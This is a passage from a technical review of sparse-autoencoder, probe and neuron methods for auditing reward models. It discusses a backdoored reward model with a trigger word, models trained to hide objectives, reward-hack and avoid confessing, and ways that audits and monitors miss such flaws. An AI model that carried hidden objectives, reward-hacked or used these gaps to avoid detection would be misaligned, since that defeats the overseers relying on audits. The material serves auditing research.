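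A linear probe on raw activations was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. The best single feature did worse. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it. Probes on five or more features came close to the raw-activation probe but transferred slightly less well to the new jailbreaks. The features therefore contained most of the information about harmful intent, but no single feature captured it. Because of these and other negative results, the team moved away from SAE research for the time being.

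Samuel Marks, who used SAEs to study verb agreement, objected that the experiment does not test whether SAEs decompose activations well. He expected that even a complete and perfectly labelled dictionary might not give sparse probes an advantage, because relying on a few concepts does not necessarily make a classifier generalise better. The DeepMind researchers replied that a useful dictionary should at least come close on a task people care about.

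Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter for names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in English and Japanese messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, the developers trained their probes on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. Probes on sparse features from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B missed fewer personal details in the real messages than probes on raw activations, including those that combined several tokens. Rakuten then deployed the feature-based version.

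Goodfire sells interpretability work, so it has an interest in this result, but it also reports that features had no advantage on English text alone and that a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task did as well or better. Goodfire suggests that its result differs from earlier studies because of a larger shift between training and test data, a smaller dictionary with less splitting, and a task that classifies single tokens instead of whole prompts. Since the features came from the same activations, their success shows that they were easier to generalise from in this setting.

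### Detecting unstable preferences

The largest advantage for SAE features over raw activations appears in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026). The study starts with pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly and changes them until the ranking flips. GPT-4o paraphrases both answers, or the researchers append phrases, such as a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. For one deliberately poisoned reward model, they insert the trigger word "SUDO" into the prompt. A small neural network then classifies pairs as altered or original, using either raw activations at layer 12 or SAE features of the same activations.

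The table gives its accuracy on Anthropic's dataset of harmless and harmful answers, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Reward model | Alteration | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Llama, 8B) | Paraphrase | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama, 8B) | Added phrases | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| Poisoned model (7B) | Trigger word | 54.3% | 92.7% |

The activations must contain any information the features do, because the encoder computed the features from them. The near-chance scores more likely result from how the researchers prepared the inputs. They averaged the activations or features over each answer's tokens, subtracted one answer's average from the other's, and took absolute values.

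Taking absolute values does more harm to raw activations than to sparse features, because concepts in raw activations usually lie along directions that mix many coordinates. Suppose a concept lies along the direction $(1, 1)$. The differences $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have dot products of 2 and 0 with that direction, but their absolute values are identical. Each sparse feature has its own coordinate, so taking the absolute value removes only the information about which answer had more of that feature. Averaging can also cancel opposite values in raw activations, but not in sparse features, because the encoder sets negative values to zero first.

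Some of the accuracy with features may come from detecting GPT-4o's style. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. Paraphrased pairs whose ranking did not flip would be a useful control for separating signs of instability from signs of rewriting.

The study also includes a fairer comparison, in which a small linear head that doesn't use absolute differences learns a correction to add to the poisoned model's score. With features as input, the head restored the right ranking for 92.0% of the pairs with added phrases, compared with 74.9% with raw activations. For paraphrases, the figures were 26.6% and 18.6%. The features' lead was therefore 17 points for added phrases and 8 for paraphrases, smaller than their leads of about 25 and 41 points in detecting altered pairs for the same model.

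### What happened when the same study discarded the error

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also contains incidental evidence about reconstruction error. Its steering method almost completely switches off 200 suspect features and, like SteerRM, discards the error when it makes this edit.

They chose a set of 200 features for each combination of two alterations and two datasets, then tested each edited model on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models. The table shows the range over the four sets.

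| Reward model and category | Original | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Llama, 8B), overall | 87.0% | 80.4–81.4% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen, 4B), overall | 83.0% | 57.9–59.8% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen, 4B), safety | 92.0% | 91.6–93.1% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen, 4B), mathematics | 73.2% | 30.6–37.2% |

The losses barely depend on which features the researchers chose, which suggests a cause common to all four edits. The obvious candidate is that they all discard the reconstruction error. The pattern across categories also fits this explanation. The researchers trained the SAEs on about 16 million tokens of conversations about harmlessness, so the reconstructions might preserve judgments about safety but lose judgments about mathematics. However, the four sets of features may overlap heavily, and the researchers did not test unedited reconstructions.

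A control on the poisoned model comes close to such a run. The researchers switched off 200 random features, about 1% of the dictionary, so the model worked from nearly complete reconstructions. This reversed 4.2% of its correct preferences on the pairs used for the trigger-word test and 13–17% on the pairs used for the other two tests. The lower figure is probably more typical, because the trigger word can flip almost any pair, while paraphrases and added phrases mostly flip pairs with small reward gaps.

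For paraphrased pairs, switching off the suspect features restored 35.4% of the flipped preferences, and switching off random features restored 34.8%, so almost none of the benefit came from identifying the right features. The benefit may have come from discarding the reconstruction error, or any disturbance of similar size may reverse a preference when the gap between the two scores is narrow. For the trigger word, by contrast, switching off the suspect features restored 95.1%, while switching off random ones restored only 14.1%.

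### Features that track whether an answer is complete

A predictor can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the judgment it appears to capture. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (August 2026) trained an SAE on layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of mathematical reasoning. It used the silhouette score to measure how well the features separate the two groups. The score is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are perfectly distinct.

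The score for separation between the groups was 0.005 across all 16,384 features. It rose to 0.79 when only the features that distinguished the groups were kept and projected onto a two-dimensional map. Choosing features because they separate the groups and then measuring separation on the same data makes a high score likely.

Simple properties of the text explained much of the difference. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the low-reward ones, and the typical high-reward text was more than twice as long. A classifier that used only the text's length, whether it had a boxed answer and whether its reasoning section was properly closed reached an AUC of 0.70. One that counted words and phrases, with no access to the model's activations, reached 0.83. The researchers conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete rather than whether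 its reasoning is good.

They also ran a Llama Scope SAE, trained on ordinary text, on the same 2,000 texts. Even its 50 most discriminating features gave a silhouette score of 0.02. The 0.79 therefore depended on training the SAE on these particular texts. A predictor should at least beat a classifier that uses only the words before it is taken as evidence that features carry a reward model's judgment.

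### SARM: a reward model with no error term

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem of reconstruction error by building a reward model that never uses a reconstruction. In their design, SARM (August 2025), they first train an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using activations at the last token of each text sequence. They then remove all the later layers, discard the SAE's decoder and connect a linear head directly to the features:

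$$r = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

They train this model on preference pairs as usual, updating the head and the layers below the SAE while keeping the encoder fixed. Each feature contributes exactly $w_i f_i$ to the score, and the reconstruction error contributes nothing to the reward gap for any pair.

The version of SARM with about 4 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, while Skywork's reward model, with 7.5 billion, scored 71.8. The table compares these two with versions of SARM whose encoder was trained on every token or replaced by a random layer of the same size.

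| Category | Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | SARM | SARM, SAE trained on every token | SARM, random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.7 | 68.5 | 68.0 | 65.7 |
| Precise instructions | 40.6 | 42.5 | 40.6 | 38.4 |
| Mathematics | 60.1 | 63.9 | 62.3 | 64.5 |
| Safety | 94.2 | 91.3 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Focus | 94.1 | 96.0 | 92.5 | 88.2 |
| Ties | 71.7 | 79.6 | 72.5 | 64.9 |
| Overall | 71.8 | 73.6 | 71.5 | 68.4 |

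SARM shows that a reward model can be competitive when its score depends only on sparse features. Its lead is less informative because most of it comes from the ties category, which tests how a model handles equally good answers. Without that category, the lead would shrink from 1.8 points to 0.7. Skywork did better on factuality and safety.

The comparison also doesn't measure what the features leave out, because the two models differ in depth and training as well. The missing control is the same half of a Llama model, trained on the same pairs, with an ordinary head on its raw activations.

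SARM's accuracy barely depended on how many features could be active. In a smaller version, the overall score was 62.0 with 48 active features and 62.9 with 240. An SAE limited to 48 active features would normally reconstruct activations much less accurately than one allowed 240. SARM may have kept its accuracy because the layers below the encoder learned to pass the information needed for the reward through whichever features were available.

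### Whether SARM's features keep their meaning

If the lower layers adapt in this way, the features can change meaning even though the encoder is fixed. A feature fires when the activation points far enough in a certain direction, but preference training changes which texts produce such activations. Suppose a feature originally fires on apologies, and the head gives it a positive weight because good refusals often contain them. Training could lower the loss further by pushing the activations of well-sourced answers in the same direction. The feature would then fire on both apologies and good sourcing, and raise the score in both cases.

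High accuracy would not reveal this change. The version with a random encoder scored 68.4, above ArmoRM's 66.5, although nobody had trained its entries to match concepts. A reward model can therefore rank answers fairly well using entries that had no meaning to begin with.

Zhang and colleagues took their labels from the finished reward model, so the labels describe what the features respond to after preference training. That training may still have turned some features into mixtures that a short label cannot describe. The published examples contain possible signs of this. The same sentence about reusable code appears under "Calculations and programming" and under "General advice", and the passages for "Ethical considerations" include a routine offer to answer more questions. But ordinary SAEs also have features like these, so preference training may not be the cause.

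A steering experiment is somewhat reassuring. The researchers picked the feature most associated with safe answers on one benchmark and multiplied its weight in the head. On a second benchmark, scores rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for everything else, including the rejected answers to the same prompts. A feature affects the score only when it fires, so this one evidently still fired mainly on safe answers. But it was the best match for safety among the dictionary's roughly 65,000 features, so the result is weak evidence about a typical feature.

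Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that features may not match human concepts, but they do not report testing whether preference training changed what the features mean. One could test this directly by running the same texts through the lower layers from before and after preference training, applying the fixed encoder to both, and comparing each feature's strengths. A second test would be to freeze the lower layers and train only the head. The features would then keep their original meanings, and the drop in accuracy would measure how much SARM depends on changing them.

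### Sparse features for editing an ordinary reward model

*SparseRM*, which Dengcan Liu and colleagues presented at AAAI in January 2026, also uses an SAE to build a lightweight preference model. Like SARM, it is a new model, so its accuracy cannot show what an existing reward model's reconstruction error contains.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) keeps the original reward model and changes only its head. It trains an encoder and decoder on the difference between the final activations of two answers, with one feature assigned in advance to each of several properties, such as length, confidence and flattery. The training signal for each feature comes from measured differences between answers and from rewritten answers that change one property. The best-matching features of an ordinary SAE trained on the same pairs had an average correlation of 0.26 with these properties,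 compared with 0.55 for the supervised features.

Liu and colleagues make the reward depend less on a property by adjusting the head along the direction in which the activation varies with that property's feature. Combining several such edits raised average accuracy across five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks designed to expose superficial preferences. Qwen3-4B trained with an edited reward model gave answers averaging 285 words, compared with 331 when trained with the original, and an independent AI judge rated their quality slightly higher.

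The choice of direction made a large difference. Using one edit per dataset, Liu and colleagues gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on the three benchmarks. When they edited along the feature's own decoder direction instead, they gained only 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The algebra suggests why. If $z_a$ is the strength of the feature for property $a$, the direction they used is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(h, z_a) = \sum_i \operatorname{Cov}(f_i, z_a)\,d_i + \operatorname{Cov}(e, z_a)$$

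The sum includes every feature that varies with the property, and the last term includes any part of the reconstruction error that varies with it. The decoder direction $d_a$ covers only one feature. Much of the reward's dependence on length or flattery therefore probably lay outside the feature assigned to it, either in other features or in the error. Liu and colleagues do not separate these two sources, but editing the head along each part of the sum in turn would separate them.

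## What an audit of labelled features can and cannot show

An audit of labelled features describes only the part of a reward model's score that the SAE captures in its features and the auditor labels correctly. Suppose 25% of the variance in the reward lies in the reconstruction error, labelled features carry 60% of the rest, and 80% of that share comes from features whose labels are correct. The audit then accounts for 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.80, or 36%, of the variance.

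| Where the reward variance lies | Share |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 25% |
| Features without labels | 30% |
| Features with wrong labels | 9% |
| Features with correct labels | 36% |

These figures are invented, and the four parts are assumed to be uncorrelated because shares can otherwise be negative. In this example, removing the reconstruction error would raise the 36% to 48%, correcting every label would raise it to 45%, and labelling the remaining features as accurately as the current ones would raise it to 60%. The auditor would therefore gain most from labelling more features.

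Auditors can't make this comparison in practice because published audits report almost none of the information it requires. None of the audits described so far reports how much of an ordinary reward model's score comes from the error. SARM scores answers from features alone, so that share is zero by design, but its developers did not get a description for every feature. Shi and colleagues report that they selected 32 safety features, but not how much of the reward those features carry. They found that GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with people's, but those ratings measure how relevant a feature is to safety, not what exactly it detects.

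Even an audit with high coverage could miss a rare flaw. Suppose a reward model adds 5 units to any answer that contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one answer in 10,000. If the reward has a standard deviation of 3, this flaw accounts for about 0.03% of its variance, so an audit that covered 99.9% of the variance could still leave it out. A language model trained against the reward model might find the phrase and use it in every answer.

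### Confirmed flaws and clean lists

If an auditor confirms a harmful feature by intervention, that is good evidence that the reward model has a flaw, but a list of harmless labels is only weak evidence that it has none. Suppose half of all reward models have a serious flaw, and an audit confirms the flaw in 36% of those models and wrongly confirms one in 2% of the sound models. A confirmed finding then raises the probability of a flaw from 50% to 95%, while a clean result lowers it only to 40%. The audit would have to find about 89% of flaws for a clean result to bring the probability below 10%.

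A reward model may also have several flaws. If it has three, and the audit has an independent 36% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 74%, and of finding all three, 5%.

The low false-alarm rate in this example depends on the intervention. An auditor can subtract the suspect feature from the activation, leave the reconstruction error in place and score the answer again. If the score changes, it depends on that feature, however much of the reward comes from elsewhere. But this doesn't show whether the reward model rewards the property named in the label. A feature for flattery might add 1 unit to the score while the reconstruction error subtracts 1, so flattery has no net effect. The auditor should therefore also add flattery to some answers, remove it from others and compare the unmodified reward model's scores.

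### SAFER as an example of a feature audit

SAFER, a method from Shi and colleagues, shows how much of this a published audit covers. They trained two reward models, based on Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, on about 102,000 safety preference pairs. They then trained an SAE on activations from three quarters of the way through each reward model's layers.

To find safety features, they added up each feature's strength at the end of every sentence, separately for preferred and rejected answers. With $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ as the two totals for feature $i$, its contrast score is

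$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features. The constant keeps features that rarely fire from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety. Shi and colleagues kept the 32 features with the top rating, in a set $S^+$ that fires more on preferred answers and a set $S^-$ that fires more on rejected ones.

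Shi and colleagues used these features to give every preference pair a safety score. For each answer, they subtracted the total strength of the $S^-$ features from that of the $S^+$ features and divided the difference by the answer's length in tokens. The pair's score is the preferred answer's value minus the rejected answer's value. In one pair with a score of 5.88, the preferred answer refuses to reveal a stranger's credit card details and the rejected answer agrees.

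Shi and colleagues tested the features by altering the preference data and training new reward models on it. The table shows the results for the smaller model when they flipped the labels on 5% of pairs, chosen in different ways.

| How they chose the pairs to flip | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No pairs flipped | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| By GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the pairs | 91.9% | 76.8% |
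| By reward gap | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| By SAFER's safety score | 71.8% | 91.3% |

SAFER lowered safety performance the most without lowering chat performance, so its features are good at identifying pairs that matter for safety. In a second test, Shi and colleagues removed the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores, which they expected to include many labelling mistakes. This raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2%. Removing random pairs gave between 91.2% and 93.0%, so SAFER has a small advantage over random removal.

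Neither test shows that the original reward model computes its scores from these features. Flipping safety-related labels would harm a new reward model regardless of how the original one worked, and any good classifier of safety-related text could have chosen the pairs.

Only the steering experiment tests the original model's scores. Strengthening one refusal feature raised the scores of preferred answers by about one unit on safety pairs, but by only 0.02 on 20 ordinary chat pairs. This is good evidence about that feature, but Shi and colleagues report no such test for the other 31. SAFER can therefore support the claim that a reward model has features related to safety, but it can't show how much of the model's judgment about safety depends on them.

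### Labels that describe the wrong property

The formatting features that Sun and colleagues switched off in SteerRM already had public labels, which GPT-4o-mini had written after seeing passages that activate each feature. Sun and colleagues published five examples:

| What the feature fires on | GPT-4o-mini's label |
|---|---|
| Markdown headings and code blocks | "terms related to software installation and usage instructions" |
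| Markers for bold and italic text | "references to data structures and functions used in programming" |
| Separators in code comments | "programming or code syntax elements" |
| Markers for bold text | "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts" |
| Double asterisks | "formatting elements or emphasis" |

Only the last label plainly names formatting. An auditor who read the other four might conclude that the reward model scores responses on software content, and test it on programming questions without noticing that it gives higher scores to headings and bold text on every topic.

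The mistake is easy to make because much of the text with Markdown headings is software documentation, so the passages that activate a heading feature share a topic as well as a format. Sun and colleagues avoided it by choosing features from pairs of answers with the same words and different formatting, which requires no labels. Their examples are illustrations, so they do not give an error rate for labels in general. Some of these features may respond to both formatting and technical content, as Sun and colleagues suggest for the first one.

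SAFER has similar cases. The feature with the highest contrast score, 0.59, fires at least 3.8 times as much on preferred answers as on rejected ones. GPT-4o labelled it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. The feature probably fires on good refusals, which mention the harm being refused, and the label gives the topic but leaves out the refusal. Taken literally, the label would mean that the training data favours harmful answers.

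Another SAFER feature, titled "harmful or unsafe content", fires more on rejected answers. But GPT-4o's longer explanation and the human one both describe text that urges people to avoid harm. In one example pair, the rejected answer refuses to explain how to stab an enemy from behind in a video game. The feature may therefore respond partly to needless refusals. If so, an auditor who relied on the title would mistake a penalty for excessive caution for a penalty for dangerous content.

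Most labels also describe only what activates a feature, but an audit depends on what the feature does to the score. Labels for neurons, the individual units of a model's MLP sublayers, have the same problem. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely, both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. At a reward model's final layer, a feature's reward alignment shows its effect on the score. At earlier layers, the auditor has to run an intervention to find that effect.

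### Blind audits with a known answer

In a blind audit, researchers plant a flaw in a model and check whether auditors who don't know about it can find it. This tests the whole procedure, including whether people or AI agents can use the labels.

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published such an experiment in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found its objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of auditing methods. The successful teams used SAEs, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. The result shows that an audit can succeed, but with only four teams and several methods, we can't tell how much the SAEs contributed.

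AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat an audit many times with different tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it or with 40,000 documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, for a total of 56 models.

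The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and Sheshadri and colleagues gave it one additional tool at a time. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran 16 audits per model with each tool, or 896 audits per tool.

The SAE tool ran the model on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 strongest features on each token. Another language model discarded tokens whose features had no common theme.

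The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second language model to write many openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models reported faults they did not have.

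Sheshadri and colleagues highlight one case where SAEs helped. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In the version trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. However, three other tools did better on the same model, succeeding in 14 or 15 of 16 audits.

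In another case, the SAE surfaced useful features but the agent didn't use them. The hidden behaviour was hardcoding the answers to test cases, and one feature concerned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The low overall benefit of SAEs could therefore come from reconstruction error, vague labels or an agent that doesn't follow up, so it doesn't measure how much the reconstructions miss. The SAEs may also have fitted the altered models less well, because Goodfire made them for the original Llama model. Sheshadri and colleagues say that more capable agents may depend less on how a tool is packaged for them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is no longer close to the strongest model available.

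Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent has to make ten guesses each time. The benchmark therefore measures how often an audit finds a flaw, but not how often it would report one in a model without any. An auditor who didn't know the answer would also have to work out which of the ten guesses, if any, was right.

Both experiments audited language models that answer users. An auditor can question such a model, let it continue a text or write part of its reply for it, and AuditBench's three best tools all work in these ways. A reward model returns only a score, so those tools have no direct equivalent. SAEs might compare better on reward models, both because they would not compete with those tools and because an auditor can rank features by their effect on the score instead of reading whichever features are strongest on general prompts.

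Reward models may be harder to audit in another respect. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of it. An ordinary reward model's flaws come from thousands of preference pairs and could be more diffuse. There seems to be no similar benchmark of reward models with planted preferences. A useful one would need to include some models without a planted preference, so that researchers could measure false alarms.

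### Features as a source of hypotheses

Many researchers would reply that an audit doesn't have to explain the whole score. A feature is worth the effort if it gives the auditor one good idea and the auditor then tests that idea on the full model. In the audits of scepticism about AI regulation, the agent got a topic from the features, then confirmed the bias by talking to the model.

Anthropic's recent work fits this view. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully decomposing models into understandable parts, and now puts more effort into monitoring models and tracing the causes of specific unwanted behaviours. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, similarly argues that the J-lens, a tool for reading a language model's intermediate activations,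 will probably be useful but limited. It could, for example, help auditors generate hypotheses about odd behaviour.

A newer tool replaces the list of features with a written description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test by researchers but its output did not mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed such findings with other methods. Agents with the tool also investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully than agents without it.

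These descriptions also have a reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation that the second model fails to rebuild. Someone who applied the method to a reward model's final activation could project this error onto the reward direction, as with an SAE's error. Readers might more easily forget that something is missing when the description is a fluent paragraph.

The reply is convincing when an audit is meant to find flaws. It doesn't help a developer who wants the audit to justify trusting a reward model, because an audit can produce good ideas and still leave any amount of the score unexplained. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability research, and warn that safety guarantees built on it may fail unexpectedly.

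### Tests that include the reconstruction error

An auditor can compensate for gaps in the features by using methods that don't depend on them. The simplest is to edit an answer and score it again, as in the ibuprofen example. The full reward model computes both scores, so they include the effect of anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

Deciding which edits to try is difficult. The reconstruction error can help, because at the final layer an auditor can compute how much it contributes to each reward gap. Suppose that in eight of the ten pairs with the largest error contributions, only one of the two answers cites a source. The auditor can then add citations to a few hundred other answers and see whether their scores rise. This uses the error as a source of hypotheses, just as an auditor would use a labelled feature. This method would still miss a trigger phrase that appears in none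 of the pairs.

An auditor can also train probes on the reward model's raw activations, which may contain information that the SAE leaves out. If a probe can detect citations, the auditor can remove the probe's direction from the activations and score the answers again. Rescoring is necessary because a model may represent something without using it. Like the probe check for absorption, this method requires somebody to suspect already that citations matter.

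Developers can also put probes in the language model they train against the reward model. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and describes probes that detect it in real time. This approach doesn't depend on where the reward model's flaw lies, because the probe detects the behaviour that the flaw encourages. But a language model might learn to write slightly longer or more flattering answers without representing this as cheating, and a probe for reward hacking could then miss it.

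### Neurons as an exact alternative

Neurons offer a way to divide up part of a reward model's computation with no reconstruction error. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the model's running total. With $a_j$ as the activation of neuron $j$ and $v_j$ as its vector, the output of an MLP sublayer in a Llama-type model is

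$$m = \sum_j a_j\, v_j$$

The model computes the output this way itself, so there is no error term. Projecting each neuron's vector $v_j$ onto the reward direction $w_r$ and multiplying by $a_j$ gives the neuron's direct contribution to the score, $a_j\,(w_r^\top v_j)$, ignoring the final normalisation.

The sum is exact only for the MLP sublayers. Attention sublayers also add to the final activation, so a neuron-based audit has to account for them separately, whereas an SAE on the final activation covers both kinds of sublayer. Direct contributions also leave out early neurons' effects through later layers, which was the problem with direct attribution in the Skywork model.

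An auditor who works with neurons also has many more active units to examine. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, about 459,000 in total, and nearly all of them are at least slightly active on every token, while an SAE has a few dozen active features. Nobody can read 459,000 contributions to one score, so the auditor has to ignore the small ones.

Recent results suggest that using neurons instead of SAE features may have fewer drawbacks than researchers once thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a language model computes its output. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a Qwen model, which raised its next-token loss by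 only 2.9%.

But the number of neurons that matter seems to grow with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models needed on each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Leaving out the other neurons also adds a new error term. Its effect on a reward may not be small even if its effect on next-token loss is, for the same reasons as with SAEs.

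Neurons also need labels. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job in the language model Qwen3-32B. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. He disputes researchers' long-held view that most neurons are unreadable because a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. His audits are preliminary, and he notes that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

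Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The neuron for "John" is consistent with this, because it is used in two unrelated questions but adds the same word in both.

Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions that AI agents wrote after experimenting on each neuron. A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching it off, although the test covered only strong activations.

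In the coverage example, using neurons removes the first loss but may increase the second. Suppose attention's contribution is negligible, the neurons an auditor has time to label carry 40% of the reward variance, and correctly labelled neurons account for 90% of that share. The audit again accounts for 36% of the variance, even though the decomposition is exact.

Neurons have the practical advantage of needing no extra training before they can be used to audit a reward model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned language model with the same neuron in the original, and this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A reward model is also a fine-tuned language model, so the same comparison could show which neurons reward training changed most. Nobody seems to have tried this yet. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected detected harmful text better than keyword search but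 usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor who already has a specific suspicion may therefore do better with a probe.
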